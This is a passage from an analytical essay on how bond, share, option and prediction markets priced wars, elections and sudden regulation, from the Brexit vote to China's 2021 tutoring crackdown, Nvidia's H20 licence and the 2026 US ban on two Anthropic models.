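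Rexer, Kapstein and Rivera (2023), in *Pricing Conflict Risk*, make essentially this objection to Chadefaux. Bond prices should fall when a war breaks out even if investors are sensible, so the size of the fall means nothing without an estimate of how large it ought to be. Chadefaux himself raises another reason for caution. A government that sees a war coming may back down, so the wars that people predict may be less likely to happen. The wars that do happen would then include an unusual number of surprises, even if investors were good at spotting danger.

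Rexer and colleagues studied 313 outbreaks of violence in 44 countries between 2004 and 2020. An outbreak was either the first recorded clash between two opponents in a country or an unusually deadly clash after an unusually long lull. They compared the daily prices of each country's foreign-currency bonds with those of countries that had no outbreaks, from 30 days before each outbreak to 30 days after. Before the outbreaks, the two groups' prices moved together. In the 91 outbreaks where a government was a combatant, its bonds were on average 0.7 points lower over the following month (on a scale where the face value is 100) and 1.2 points lower by day 15. Fighting between private armed groups, such as Mexican drug cartels, had no detectable effect, and neither did attacks on civilians, although the press covered those attacks the most.

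Investors also seem to have distinguished serious threats to the state from lesser ones. Bond prices fell by about 2 points when the first clash was within 25 miles of the capital and by 0.5 points when it was further away. They fell by about 2 points when rebels wanted to take over the government and by 0.5 points when they wanted control of a region. In countries that had been through major conflict in each of the previous ten years, a new outbreak had almost no effect, presumably because investors had already priced in the risk of conflict.

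To judge whether the average fall was the right size, Rexer and colleagues built a simple model of a bond. They estimated that a year of conflict lowers a country's output by 5.8% and assumed that it lowers the payments on the bond by the same share. A country in conflict has about an 83% chance of being in conflict the next year, against about 3% for a country at peace. The gap between those two chances is 0.8, and it shrinks by a fifth with each further year. News that a conflict has begun therefore lowers the payment expected t years from now by

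5.8% × 0.8^t.

On a ten-year bond paying 5.5% interest, these losses are worth about 1.8 points today. Investors should have priced some of this in beforehand, because countries in the data were in conflict 14% of the time. That leaves a correct fall of

(1 − 0.14) × 1.8 ≈ 1.55 points.

Bond prices had fallen by 14% of this amount on the first day, 54% by day 5 and 76% by day 15. Rexer and colleagues attribute the delay to the time it takes for reliable news to emerge from a conflict, and press coverage settles at about the same time as prices. They think the remaining gap most likely exists because investors slightly underestimate the cost of conflict, at 4.4% of output a year instead of 5.8%, though it may just be statistical noise.

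The assumption about payments is the weakest part of this argument. Most governments at war pay in full and a few default on a large part of their debt, rather than all trimming every payment by a few percent. Ukraine's bonds fell to 22 cents on the dollar in the month after Russia invaded in February 2022. If investors lose more in rare disasters like that than output figures suggest, the correct fall was larger than 1.55 points and investors underreacted by more than the study estimates. The sample also consists largely of governments fighting rebels and jihadists, so it can't settle whether investors misjudge wars between states, which are a large part of the history Chadefaux studied.

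The slide after the first day is better evidence of mispricing than the first drop. On average, someone who sold a bond at the end of the first day could have bought it back about one point cheaper on day 15, before trading costs, so the first day's price was too high. But a one-point profit is small, and individual cases varied widely around the average.

Long-run returns offer another test of whether lenders charged enough for the risk of war. In *Sovereign Bonds Since Waterloo*, Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch collected 266,000 monthly prices of foreign-currency government bonds from 1815 to 2016. Investors earned more than 6% a year after inflation, even after defaults and major wars, 3 to 4 percentage points more than on US or British government bonds. Lenders as a group evidently charged enough for risk overall, though they may have undercharged for war and overcharged for other risks.

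The most direct test of whether prices track the danger of war is to follow them through tense periods. *The war puzzle* (Brune, Hens and colleagues, 2014) did this for shares, using news coverage to estimate how likely each large international conflict since 1945 was to become a war. Share prices tended to fall as war became more likely, so investors were pricing it in. When war broke out, prices rose if it had been expected and fell if it came as a surprise. The rise is odd, because even an outbreak that investors had thought 90% likely should bring a small further fall. Brune and colleagues could not explain it by investors' dislike of risk. *The Economic Effects of Violent Conflict* reports a similar pattern across countries, with national share markets reacting positively to the start of a conflict more often than negatively. So a rise in shares on the first day of a war is poor evidence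 that the danger has passed.

### Threats before the fighting

Bond prices also respond to threats. In *Wars, threats, and the sovereign bond market*, Federle, Greenwood and colleagues (2026) used more than 300,000 monthly prices from more than 90 countries, going back to 1822. They found that military threats lowered the prices of the threatened country's bonds but not those of the country making the threat. The likely aggressor's bonds would therefore give little early warning of a war, although Austria's bonds in July 1914 were an exception.

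However, a fall in bond prices after a threat is a forecast only in a weak sense. The threat is public, so an observer may learn nothing from the price that newspapers have not already reported. The threat may also do harm without a war, since a threatened government has to spend more on its army and may lose foreign investors. Federle and colleagues see this as a way for strong states to put economic pressure on weaker ones.

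Gamboa-Estrada and Romero (2026), in *Geopolitical risk and emerging market sovereign risk premia*, measured how government bond spreads in 13 emerging economies responded to geopolitical risk between 2005 and 2025. They used an index that counts newspaper articles about geopolitical tension, with separate counts for threats and for acts such as invasions and terrorist attacks. When the threat index rose by one standard deviation (a typical-sized move), spreads widened by about 5 basis points in the same month. An equal rise in the index of acts widened them by about 2, too little to distinguish from zero. They think investors may have priced in part of the damage by the time the acts occurred. The index is the same for every country, though, so spreads in Peru or Malaysia can widen because of tension in the Middle East. The response probably reflects a lower appetite for risky bonds in general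 much more than a belief that a particular country will go to war.

How much spreads respond to tension also depends on the state of the markets. Gamboa-Estrada and Romero estimated how the same rise in tension would affect the cost of insuring against default under the financial conditions of December 2021, two months before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and of June 2022, four months after it. The cost would have risen by less than usual in December and by much more than usual in June. Spreads may therefore respond least when markets are calm before a war.

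### Moscow, February 2022

Russia massed troops near Ukraine for months before it invaded, and the US government warned publicly that an attack was coming. Moscow's main share index fell by more than a quarter between its peak in October 2021 and 22 February 2022. On 24 February, the day of the invasion, it fell by a third.

With its peak set at 100, the index stood at about 72 just before the invasion and 48 after it. If peace was certain to return it to 100, the market-implied probability of an invasion was (100 − 72) ÷ (100 − 48), or 54%. That is probably too high, because rising interest rates had also hurt Russian shares. With a peacetime value of 85, the probability would be 35%. Either way, many investors had taken the threat seriously, and the invasion still cost them more than they had priced in. Economania's *The Russo-Ukrainian Crisis* (2024), which models trading between informed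 and uninformed investors, similarly concludes that a gradually growing number of investors saw the escalation coming.

The fall on 24 February was not the market's full reaction, because the Moscow exchange did not open for share trading the following Monday and stayed shut for almost a month. Investors could still trade certificates representing shares in Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, in London, where the price fell to about one US cent before the London exchange suspended trading on 3 March. Sberbank was still operating and was worth far more than that to a Russian owner. The certificates were priced so low because foreigners might never be able to collect on them, so the price is weak evidence of what investors expected to happen to the bank or to Russia.

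Exchanges had done the same in 1914. Vienna closed on 27 July, the rest of continental Europe by 30 July, and London and New York on 31 July. London reopened on 4 January 1915, and New York did not lift its last restrictions until April. Ferguson thinks that prices might have collapsed as badly as in 1929 if the exchanges had stayed open. The falls of 9 to 23% by the end of 1914 come from scattered deals that brokers made in the street, and nobody knows what prices would have been in a full market. Records of wartime prices therefore omit the days when investors were most frightened, so studies that use them tend to understate how badly investors thought the war would go.

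Ukraine's foreign-currency bonds had a market price throughout because investors traded them abroad. *When the guns roar* (2026) reports that their spreads widened as military action escalated between September 2021 and July 2024, so they remained a usable measure of the war long after the Moscow index had stopped being one. When share trading in Moscow resumed on 24 March 2022, the authorities banned short selling and barred most foreigners from selling, and the government had already told its wealth fund to buy shares. The index rose that day, but most people who wanted to sell could not.

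## Elections that markets misjudged

Forecasts should be at their best for elections, because investors know the date, which they rarely do for a coup or a war, pollsters publish results for months beforehand, and exchanges list contracts on the winner. Investors can still be wrong about the result, by giving the eventual winner too small a chance, or about the winner's effect on the value of companies and currencies. They were mostly wrong about the result in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, and about both in that year's US presidential election. In Brazil in October 2026 they were wrong about the result, and it is too early to tell about the effect.

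### The Brexit referendum

The UK voted to leave the EU on 23 June 2016. Bookmakers' odds implied about a 20% chance of Leave in the final week (4 to 1 against) and about 9% just after voting closed (10 to 1 against). Tom Auld, a finance researcher at Cambridge, points out that the polls were much closer than these odds implied. A YouGov poll published two minutes after voting closed put Remain on 51.6%, with a standard error of 3 points. Given that result, sampling error alone would give Leave about a 30% chance, and polls usually have other errors too.

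One surprising result doesn't prove the odds wrong, because a 20% chance should come up one time in five. Prices on the night of the Brexit count are better evidence. The 382 voting areas announced their results over several hours, while almost no other news affected the pound. Auld and Linton (2017), in *The behaviour of betting and currency markets*, started from a political scientist's published forecast for each area and recalculated Leave's chances after every announcement. By 1:17 a.m. ten areas had reported. Eight had voted for Leave more heavily than expected, and the average surprise was 3.2 points, enough to put Leave ahead if the other areas followed the same pattern. Prices did not fully reflect a Leave win until well after 4 a.m., and the BBC called the result at 4:39.

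Auld estimates that bettors and currency traders were both about three hours late. The 2017 version had found that bettors were quicker, but the two researchers published a correction in 2023. Traders seem to have treated each surprising local result as a local exception. In general elections, about 30% of the variation in polling errors across areas comes from a national error that all areas share. The model reproduces the market's delay only if that share is 1% or less. The researchers chose the model's settings after the event, but changing them made little difference to the delay. Lack of money can't explain the delay either, since bettors on the exchange Betfair traded £51 million that night and currency traders traded about $5.5 billion of pound futures.

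Investors had a better idea of how a Leave vote would affect the pound. *Implied Distributions from GBPUSD Risk-Reversals and Implication for Brexit Scenarios* (Clark and Amen, 2017) uses the prices of options to buy or sell pounds for dollars just after the vote. Options exist at many exchange rates, and their prices together show how likely investors think each range of rates is. For every trading day from 24 February to 22 June 2016, Clark and Amen split the resulting distribution into a Remain scenario and a Leave scenario. On average, the options implied a 30.6% chance of Leave and a pound worth about $1.37 if Leave won. The pound fell from $1.4877 on the day of the vote to $1.3622 the day after.

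That match makes the method look somewhat better than it was. The daily estimates of the pound's value after a Leave vote ranged from $1.29 to $1.45. On the first day of the study, the 95% range around the estimate ran from $1.03 to $1.62, which is too wide to rule out much. Clark and Amen had predicted $1.10 to $1.30 before the vote by reading the option prices by eye, and the two-scenario model came later. Still, option buyers had the direction right and the size of the move roughly right months ahead.

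The pound fell further after the Brexit referendum because investors had wrongly expected Remain to win. Options had implied an average fall of 4.5% if Leave won, but the pound rose from $1.439 on 10 June to almost $1.49 by the day of the vote, then lost 8.4%. If investors gave Leave a 10% chance just before the result, the full difference in the pound's value between the two outcomes was about 9.3% (8.4 ÷ 0.9).

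### The US presidential election of 2016

In the US election that November, two economists tried to measure the effect of a Donald Trump victory before anyone voted. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2016), in *What do financial markets think of the 2016 election?*, used the first televised debate, on the evening of 26 September, which most viewers thought Hillary Clinton won. Between 9 and 11 p.m., the price of a contract paying $1 if she became president rose from 63 to 69 cents, and futures on the S&P 500 rose 0.71%. If the debate changed the candidates' chances and nothing else, then

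gap between the two outcomes = 0.71% ÷ 0.06 ≈ 12%.

Investors valued the S&P 500 at about 2,229 under Clinton and 1,975 under Trump, compared with 2,135 before the debate. The same calculation for Bush and Kerry in 2004 gave a gap of about 2%.

The measurement was careful. The index moved by about 0.18% on a typical Monday evening, and only 1.2% of Monday evenings since 2010 had seen a larger move than the one during the debate. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found no other financial news during those two hours. The Mexican peso rose more than any other currency, as expected given Trump's threats to restrict trade and immigration. Wolfers and Zitzewitz thought the method could help voters because it gives an estimate before the vote. British shares fell 11% in dollar terms when the country voted to leave the EU, but that was too late to inform voters.

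The two economists later did the same for three other campaign shocks, listed in *What Did Financial Markets Think of the 2016 Election* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2018): the release of a tape in which Trump boasted of assaulting women, and two letters about Clinton from the director of the FBI. The tape is weak evidence because the scandal unfolded over a weekend, when markets were closed, and the 2016 paper acknowledges that the price moves were consistent with either a large effect or none. Together, though, the price moves around the four events implied that a surprise Trump win would cut the S&P 500 by 11%.

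After Trump won the 2016 election, S&P 500 futures fell about 5% overnight, but by the close of trading the next day the index was about 1% higher than before the election. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2018) concluded in *The "Standard Error" of Event Studies* that "today's event study may not reveal tomorrow's market expectation."

The overnight fall suggests that the debate-based estimate of investors' beliefs was correct, at least in direction, and that investors then changed their minds. Part of the 12% may have been a risk premium. Contracts on future share-price volatility became cheaper during the debate as Clinton's chances rose, so investors evidently expected more volatility under Trump. They may have needed less compensation for that risk once they were judging a president-elect rather than a campaign. The election also gave Republicans both houses of Congress, which made a cut in company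 taxes more likely, whereas the debate-based estimate averaged over the Congresses Trump might have had. One election isn't enough evidence to separate these explanations.

Shares had risen on news of a Republican win in almost every US presidential election since 1880, and that record would have been a better guide to 2016 than the debate. By the end of the first trading day after the vote, 2016 no longer looked like the strong exception Wolfers and Zitzewitz had described.

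### Brazil, October 2026

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who leads the Brazilian left, faced Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, son of the right-wing former president Jair Bolsonaro, in a runoff on 25 October 2026. The Irish Times' *Lula's shock election victory in Brazil* (2026) reports that the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi gave Bolsonaro roughly an 80% chance of winning. *LatAm and Africa Prediction Markets, Week of 26 Oct* (Ncube, 2026) puts Lula's chance on voting day at 18.5%. Lula won with 51.8% of the valid votes.

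Bettors corrected themselves much faster than in 2016. Mendoza (2026), in *Bettors Back Lula at 91%, Expect Close Finish*, reports that the two exchanges already gave Lula a 91% chance of winning when the official count was 50.4% to 49.6%. A running total that close is weak evidence of the final result by itself, so traders were presumably looking at which regions had still to report, which they had failed to do with the early results on Brexit night.

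Share and currency traders could react only when their markets opened. The Ibovespa, the main share index, fell 13.88% on the Monday, according to Mann (2026) in *Brazil Stocks Fall 13.9% After Lula's Win*. La Nación's *Elecciones en Brasil* (2026) reports that the dollar rose by as much as 12% against the real, its biggest jump since Brazil let the currency float in 1999. Other contracts also moved, with the odds of a cut in Brazil's interest rate dropping from 90.5% to 24.5%, as Ncube notes.

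Using the 18.5% chance, one can work out what shares would have done if Bolsonaro had won. With the index at 100 before the vote and 86.1 after it, its value under Bolsonaro must have been

(100 − 0.185 × 86.1) ÷ 0.815 ≈ 103.

Investors therefore stood to gain 3% from the result they expected and to lose 14% from the other. Brazilian shares had been rising for months before the vote, and the fall undid that rally, according to 24EcoNews' *Lula's reelection triggers worst Brazilian market rout in years* (2026). Share prices and betting odds agreed in mid-October, but this was much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasts, because the two sets of traders read the same polls and watch each other's prices.

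People in the industry think the betting markets did not fail. *Lula's upset not indicative of prediction market flaws, experts say* (Rybaltowski, 2026) presents the result as further evidence that traders can change their minds. That is true, but it does not help anyone who relied on the price the day before. A better defence, which also applies to Brexit, is that one upset at these odds proves little.

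EconoTimes' *FhantomBets Said Professional Traders Rated Lula's Runoff Chance at 30% to 40%* (2026) reports a different account from a Polymarket trader, who blamed small bettors for pushing Bolsonaro's price too high. The trader made this claim after the result. Professionals who believed those odds could have expected a profit of almost 90% in a few days by buying Lula's contract at 18.5 cents.

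Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal* on 2026 elections in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin, where the losers had been favourites at odds as high as 90%. If each loser had an 85% chance of winning and the contests were independent, the probability of three upsets would be about 1 in 300. That figure exaggerates the problem, because journalists picked the three from a year's elections after seeing the results. Forty contests with favourites at 85% would produce six upsets on average. A fair test needs every contract. In the hundreds of millions of trades that Le studied, political favourites won more often than their prices implied.

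It is not yet clear whether investors also misjudged Lula's effect. Unlike in 2016, prices did not reverse on the first day. MercoPress' *Brazil's real plunges more than 8% and São Paulo stocks slump* (2026) reports that Ibovespa futures fell 15% on the Monday, and the index closed nearly as low. Analysts quoted by La Nación expected the real to recover after the initial shock. A lasting recovery without other good news would suggest that investors had first priced the real too low.

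### What investors pay for cover on election day

Three elections chosen because they surprised people cannot show how markets treat elections in general. *The Price of Political Uncertainty* (Kelly, Pastor and Veronesi, 2014) covers 64 national elections and 216 appearances by countries at global or European summits, across 20 countries with data up to 2012. It uses options on each country's share index. A put, an option to sell, insures against a fall in the index, and its price reflects how large a swing investors fear. Traders express this as implied volatility, the size of price swings that would justify the option's price.

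For each event, the three economists took options that expired soon after it, which covered the holder on the day itself. They compared these with options on the same index that expired about a month earlier and a month later, each measured at the same distance from its expiry:

extra volatility = volatility for the event month − average volatility for the two neighbouring months.

If the implied volatilities were 28% for the month before the election, 30% for the election month and 29% for the month after, the election month's extra volatility would be 1.5 points, which is 30% minus the average of the other two months. Subtracting that average removes any general nervousness that affects all three months, such as nervousness about a financial crisis.

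Implied volatility averaged 1.43 points higher for options that spanned an election or summit, against a normal level of 27.8%, which made ordinary one-month protection about 5.1% more expensive. The increase was larger for options that protected only against big falls, at 9.6% for those that paid out after a 5% fall in the index and 16% for those that paid out after a 10% fall. Insuring the whole S&P 500 for one month in March 2014 would have cost over $15 billion more if the month had included a political event. Kelly and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of dates without elections or summits, and almost none produced an effect as large.

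The extra cost was about 8% in a weak economy and 1% in a strong one, and it rose as the leading candidates drew closer in the polls. The closest case to institutional instability is the Greek election of June 2012, which many people saw as a vote on whether Greece would keep the euro. Investors knew when the danger would come and which countries it threatened. Before the vote, the extra volatility was 10.3 points in Spain and 7.7 in Italy, the countries that investors thought might leave the euro next. It was smallest in Sweden and Switzerland, which do not use the euro.

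But these prices do not show who will win. Suppose shares will be worth V1 if one candidate wins, with probability q, and V0 if the other does. The typical size of the swing on election day (its standard deviation) is

|V0 − V1| × √(q × (1 − q)).

The formula gives the same swing for q and 1 − q. In Brazil, where the gap between the outcomes was about 17% of the index, it gives a swing of 6.6% whether Lula's chance was 18.5% or 81.5%, and 8.5% for an even race. An expensive option could therefore reflect either a close race with modest stakes or a lopsided race with much larger ones.

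Comparing options with many different strike prices can separate the two, because a small chance of a big fall mostly raises the cost of options that pay out only after a big fall. Clark and Amen relied on this for the pound, but they had to assume that a Leave vote would lower it. Options also carry a risk premium. In the periods Kelly and colleagues studied, options cost more than later price swings justified, and the gap was larger around political events, so part of the 5.1% is this premium.

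### An election in which AI is an issue

A scheduled vote is about the easiest political event for a market to price, even when anger at AI influences it, as it partly did in the US midterms of November 2026. Investors can draw on polls, event contracts and options that expire just after the vote. They can still be wrong about the winner, but they know in advance that the result is uncertain and can buy protection.

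What the winner will do about AI is harder to price. Suppose that a win for the party more hostile to AI would raise the chance of a harsh law from 10% to 30%, and that the law would cut AI companies' shares by 20%. The win would then lower those shares by about 4%. If investors had already given the party an even chance, the shares would fall by only about 2% on the news, which is an ordinary daily move for a volatile technology company. A much larger fall could mean that investors expected a likelier or harsher law, or that they were reacting to other news.

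Even the direction of an AI policy's effect on share prices is uncertain. A licensing rule might reduce a large AI company's sales but also keep out smaller rivals. In 2016 investors had more than a year to study Trump and more than a century of elections to compare him with, and they still reversed their view of his effect within a day. They have no comparable record of past elections for judging AI policy.

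Options that expire soon after the vote would not cover the law either, since a legislature might pass it a year later or never. Repeating the debate method could give an early estimate. This would involve finding a campaign event that shifts the candidates' chances at a quiet hour and checking whether AI companies' shares move more than the rest of the index. The result would show what investors believed that evening about the two parties' effect on AI companies, and they could change their minds before a bill reached a vote.

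## Sudden regulation, from tutoring firms to AI models

A legislature usually takes months to pass a law, and investors can follow the debate, but a few senior officials can issue an order in days. Chinese leaders upended private tutoring this way in July 2021, and the US government issued similar orders affecting an Nvidia chip in 2025 and two Anthropic AI models in 2026. Investors had months of warning in China, mixed signals about the chip and almost no warning about the models.

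### China's tutoring companies

New Oriental and TAL Education, two of China's largest private tutoring companies, were listed in New York. The July 2021 rules required companies that taught the school curriculum to become non-profits, so they could no longer pay dividends from that business. The rules also barred foreign capital and new share listings, and banned lessons at weekends and in school holidays. Industry executives quoted in Caixin's *Chinese Education Stocks on NYSE Collapse Amid New Crackdown* (2021) thought the limits on hours alone could cut business by 70–90%.

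Investors had known since February that tutoring companies might face fines and new rules. On 21 May, President Xi Jinping told the government to rein in the industry, according to the South China Morning Post's *China bans off-campus tutoring in education overhaul that sets off market rout*. The newspaper's *Chinese tutoring platform New Oriental slides to record low* reports that New Oriental's Hong Kong shares fell 7.3% one day that month and as much as 15% the next day. Class Central's *End of an Era as China Puts an End to For-Profit Tutoring* gives the New York share prices before the rules leaked and on 23 July, the day they leaked.

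| Company | 15 Feb | 22 July | 23 July | Fall before the leak | Fall on the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Oriental | $19.28 | $6.40 | $2.93 | 67% | 54% |
| TAL Education | $90.15 | $20.52 | $6.00 | 77% | 71% |
| Gaotu | $103.27 | $9.57 | $3.52 | 91% | 63% |
| China Online Education | $24.35 | $6.73 | $3.79 | 72% | 44% |
| Youdao | $32.50 | $22.18 | $12.72 | 32% | 43% |

In dollars, about four fifths of New Oriental's and TAL's losses came before the leak. Even so, someone who bought TAL on 22 July, thinking that its 77% fall already allowed for the worst, lost 71% in a day. Measuring from 15 February also slightly overstates investors' foresight, because TAL's price was then within a dollar of its high for the year. Tutoring rules did not cause the whole fall, since Chinese authorities were also increasing their scrutiny of all US-listed companies.

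The government published the rules on Saturday 24 July. The following Monday, New Oriental fell another 34% and TAL 27%, according to The PIE News' *Beijing regulations see Chinese edtech stocks plummet* (2021). New Oriental was then at $1.94. If it was worth $19.28 without a crackdown and $1.94 with one, its $6.40 price on 22 July implied a crackdown probability of (19.28 − 6.40) ÷ (19.28 − 1.94), or 74%. The same price could equally mean that investors were certain of a crackdown but expected a much milder one.

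The evidence better fits the second reading, that investors judged the probability of regulation roughly correctly but badly underestimated its consequences. In May an analyst had talked about limits on teaching hours and homework leading parents to spend less, a much milder outcome than a ban on profit. One senior executive told Caixin that many companies had been planning to expand into smaller cities. When the rules leaked, the Chinese broker CICC called them "tougher than market expectations" in a note quoted by Rappler.

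Beijing had sent the document to local authorities on 20 July, before the leak, and education staff in several cities confirmed to Caixin that they had it. Many officials could therefore have traded on it, or told someone who could, as people close to the Cold War coups seem to have done. Yet New Oriental's shares closed on 22 July at more than twice the next day's price.

Even on 23 July, investors may have doubted the leaked text, since the companies said they had received no official notice. If New Oriental was worth $6.40 if the leak was false and $1.94 if it was true, Friday's close of $2.93 implies a 78% chance that it was true. This estimate is rough because prices were still unsettled on Monday. Yicai Global reports that TAL lost over 78% in two trading days and then recovered to $6.40, above its Friday close.

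### The licence for Nvidia's H20

The H20 was the main AI chip that Nvidia could legally sell in China. In the second week of April 2025, US officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the chip, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April they added that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to the company filing quoted by TheFly. Nvidia disclosed the requirement on 15 April and said it expected charges of up to about $5.5 billion for unsold chips, purchase commitments and related reserves.

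Nvidia's shares fell 6% in after-hours trading (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*), or almost 7% according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia was worth well over $2 trillion, so a 6% fall was more than $120 billion, over twenty times the $5.5 billion charge. The charge covered only chips and orders that Nvidia was already committed to. The rest of the fall presumably reflected years of lost Chinese sales and a greater chance of further controls. The rule also covered a chip made by Nvidia's rival AMD, so competitors would not simply take over those sales.

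It is unclear how much investors had priced in beforehand. They knew that the US government restricted chip exports to China and might tighten the rules, but the latest news suggested that it would not. NPR had reported that the Trump administration had backed off its plan to restrict the H20 after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, and that headline was still circulating alongside AP's *Tech shares fall* (2025). If Nvidia's shares had risen on NPR's report, part of the fall on 15 April only reversed that rise.

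An event study would be difficult here. Nvidia's shares had been swinging since President Trump announced tariffs on 2 April, according to the Bangkok Post's *Nvidia expects $5.5 bn hit as US targets chips sent to China*, so there is no calm period just before the news to use for comparison. Nvidia also makes up a large part of the US share indices, and other technology shares fell with it, so subtracting the market's return would hide part of the effect, as it does for a coup. The swings in Nvidia's share price would also have hidden any insider selling in the days when its managers and some officials knew about the licence but the public did not.

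### Two models withdrawn on a Friday

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a limited version of its Mythos 5 model. It offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations because of that model's skill in finding security flaws. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that users could get around Fable's safeguards. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes what followed as a frantic effort by senior officials to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

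The effort failed, and on Friday afternoon the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model. The ban included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

Investors had reason to expect some kind of trouble. In February the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company pushed for limits on the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. But the most recent official signal was reassuring. Ten days before the ban, President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary security vetting of the most advanced models, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

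Anthropic, the company most affected, had no public share price at the time because it did not list its shares until 19 November. The closest substitute was a contract on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, that let traders bet on Anthropic's share price without owning shares. Malwa's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown* reports that the contract fell 3.7% to about $1,627 on the news.

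The contract had traded above $1,800 after Fable's release. The 3.7% fall to $1,627 started from about $1,690, so the price had apparently dropped at least 6% before the ban became public. That earlier drop could reflect a leak, since Amazon staff and White House officials knew of the problem by Thursday, or fading excitement about the launch. Only $8.6 million in bets was outstanding on the contract, for a company worth nearly $1 trillion, so a single trader could have moved the price.

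Traders could not easily correct a wrong price on Hyperliquid either, because arbitrage would have required trading Anthropic's private shares as well. Bankless reported in May that the company regarded any unauthorised transfer of those shares as void. Private sales are therefore also of little use as evidence, and no published price from one during the ban has been found.

Amazon's shares are a natural place to look for an effect of the ban. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, and more than half of its record profit in the previous quarter came from Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks extend gains as oil tumbles on Iran deal* (2026) reports that on Monday 15 June, the first trading day after the ban, the S&P 500 rose 1.65% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq rose 3.07%, after Trump announced a deal to end the war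 with Iran. It does not mention Anthropic. Amazon and Alphabet fell a week later, while the ban was still in force, but Reuters' *U.S. tech megacaps slide as SpaceX extends slump, AI expense concerns grow* (2026) attributes this to worries about spending on AI.

These reports show no reaction to the ban, and a small one would be hard to find. If the stake made up 5% of Amazon's value and fell 3.7%, Amazon's shares would fall by about 0.2%, far less than the whole market moved that Monday.

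Prediction markets offered contracts on when the ban would end, but only after it had begun. The rules of a Polymarket contract listed by Struct (2026) describe the shutdown, so nobody could have bought the contract beforehand. The prices below come from Kalshi, CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026) and Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* (2026).

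| Exchange and date | Event | Price | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, about 17 June | Access back before 1 July | 57% | No, by a day |
| Kalshi, about 17 June | Access back before 10 July | 67% | Yes |
| Kalshi, about 17 June | Access back before 17 July | 75% | Yes |
| Polymarket, 17 June | Ban on foreign use lifted by 30 June | 29.5% | Yes, on the last day |
| Polymarket, 24 June | US customers' access back by 30 June | 41% | No, by a day |

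The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026). Traders had the timing about right, since they put roughly even odds on an event that came within a day of the deadline. But these markets were very small, and the contract priced at 29.5% had attracted $24,850 of trading from 190 people.

Kalshi's traders also gave Claude, Anthropic's family of models, a 62% chance of ranking as the best AI at the end of the year, so they don't seem to have expected lasting damage. Eighteen days without two models costs at most 5% of a year's revenue, and a fast-growing company's value depends mostly on what it earns in later years. If the 3.7% fall on Hyperliquid was more than noise, it probably reflected concern about what the government might do next time.

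### Whether investors charge for AI risk in general

Investors who cannot predict when the next regulatory order will come might still demand a higher return on the shares most exposed to AI policy. Shen's September 2026 study, *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, tests for such a premium. Shen took 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained both a term for AI, such as "chatbot", and a word for risk, such as "threat".

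A topic model, which groups words that tend to appear together, found 18 topics in these articles. Shen read the 20 most typical articles for each topic and dropped the four topics for which fewer than five of the 20 described a harm from AI. Shen then compared the vocabulary of the other 14 topics with the definitions in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts AI risks into seven groups. The topics matched four of the groups: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. None matched the group for failures of AI systems themselves, so the study provides no evidence on whether investors worry about such failures.

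Each group received a daily news score:

score = sum over the day's articles of (share of the article on each topic × that topic's weight in the group).

One topic, for example, has a weight of 36% in the misinformation group, so an article half about that topic adds 0.18 to the day's misinformation score. Shen predicted each day's score from the previous day's and kept the prediction error, because only unexpected news should move prices. These daily surprises are the study's "news factors".

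Shen then measured how strongly each company's shares had moved with each factor over the previous three months. For each factor, Shen simulated buying the group of shares that had tended to rise most with it and selling short the group at the other extreme, repeating this each month from April 2017 to December 2025. For misinformation, this earned an abnormal return of 0.49–0.57% a month, or about 6–7% a year. The returns for the other three factors were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Shen also tested whether exposure to misinformation was related to the following month's returns across about 3,700 companies, and found a positive relationship in all 30 versions of the test. The result also held before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

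The result of thirty out of thirty is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every version reuses largely the same shares and years. In the portfolio test, only 24 of 75 versions differed reliably from zero, even by a lenient standard. Before Shen adjusted for other known influences on returns, the gap was 0.43% a month, which chance could explain. The difference in measured exposure between the two extreme groups also shrank by about 95% in the month after Shen formed them. It is hard to see why investors would demand a premium for a sensitivity that has mostly gone by the time they hold the share.

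"Misinformation" is also a misleading name for the factor. The most common words in its underlying topic include "Trump", "president", "TikTok", "election" and "policy". The factor peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, US executive orders on AI and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments. Because the score is that one topic multiplied by a constant, the results would be identical if Shen had called it "AI politics".

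Shen interprets more of this news as a sign of clearer rules. In this view, shares that do well when the rules become clearer do badly when the rules are uncertain, so investors want a higher return for holding them. This is plausible, and companies that invest heavily, which should care most about stable rules, were more exposed to the factor. But Shen arrived at the interpretation after seeing which factor had worked.

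The result is hard to interpret as a price that investors put on instability. If this news signalled trouble, shares that rose with it would act as insurance, and investors would accept a lower return on them. Shen found a higher return. The factor also has almost no correlation with changes in the volatility implied by share options (0.005) or in a newspaper index of economic policy uncertainty (−0.045). The second figure also fits poorly with Shen's own interpretation, although the index covers all economic policy and AI may be too small a part of it to affect the correlation noticeably.

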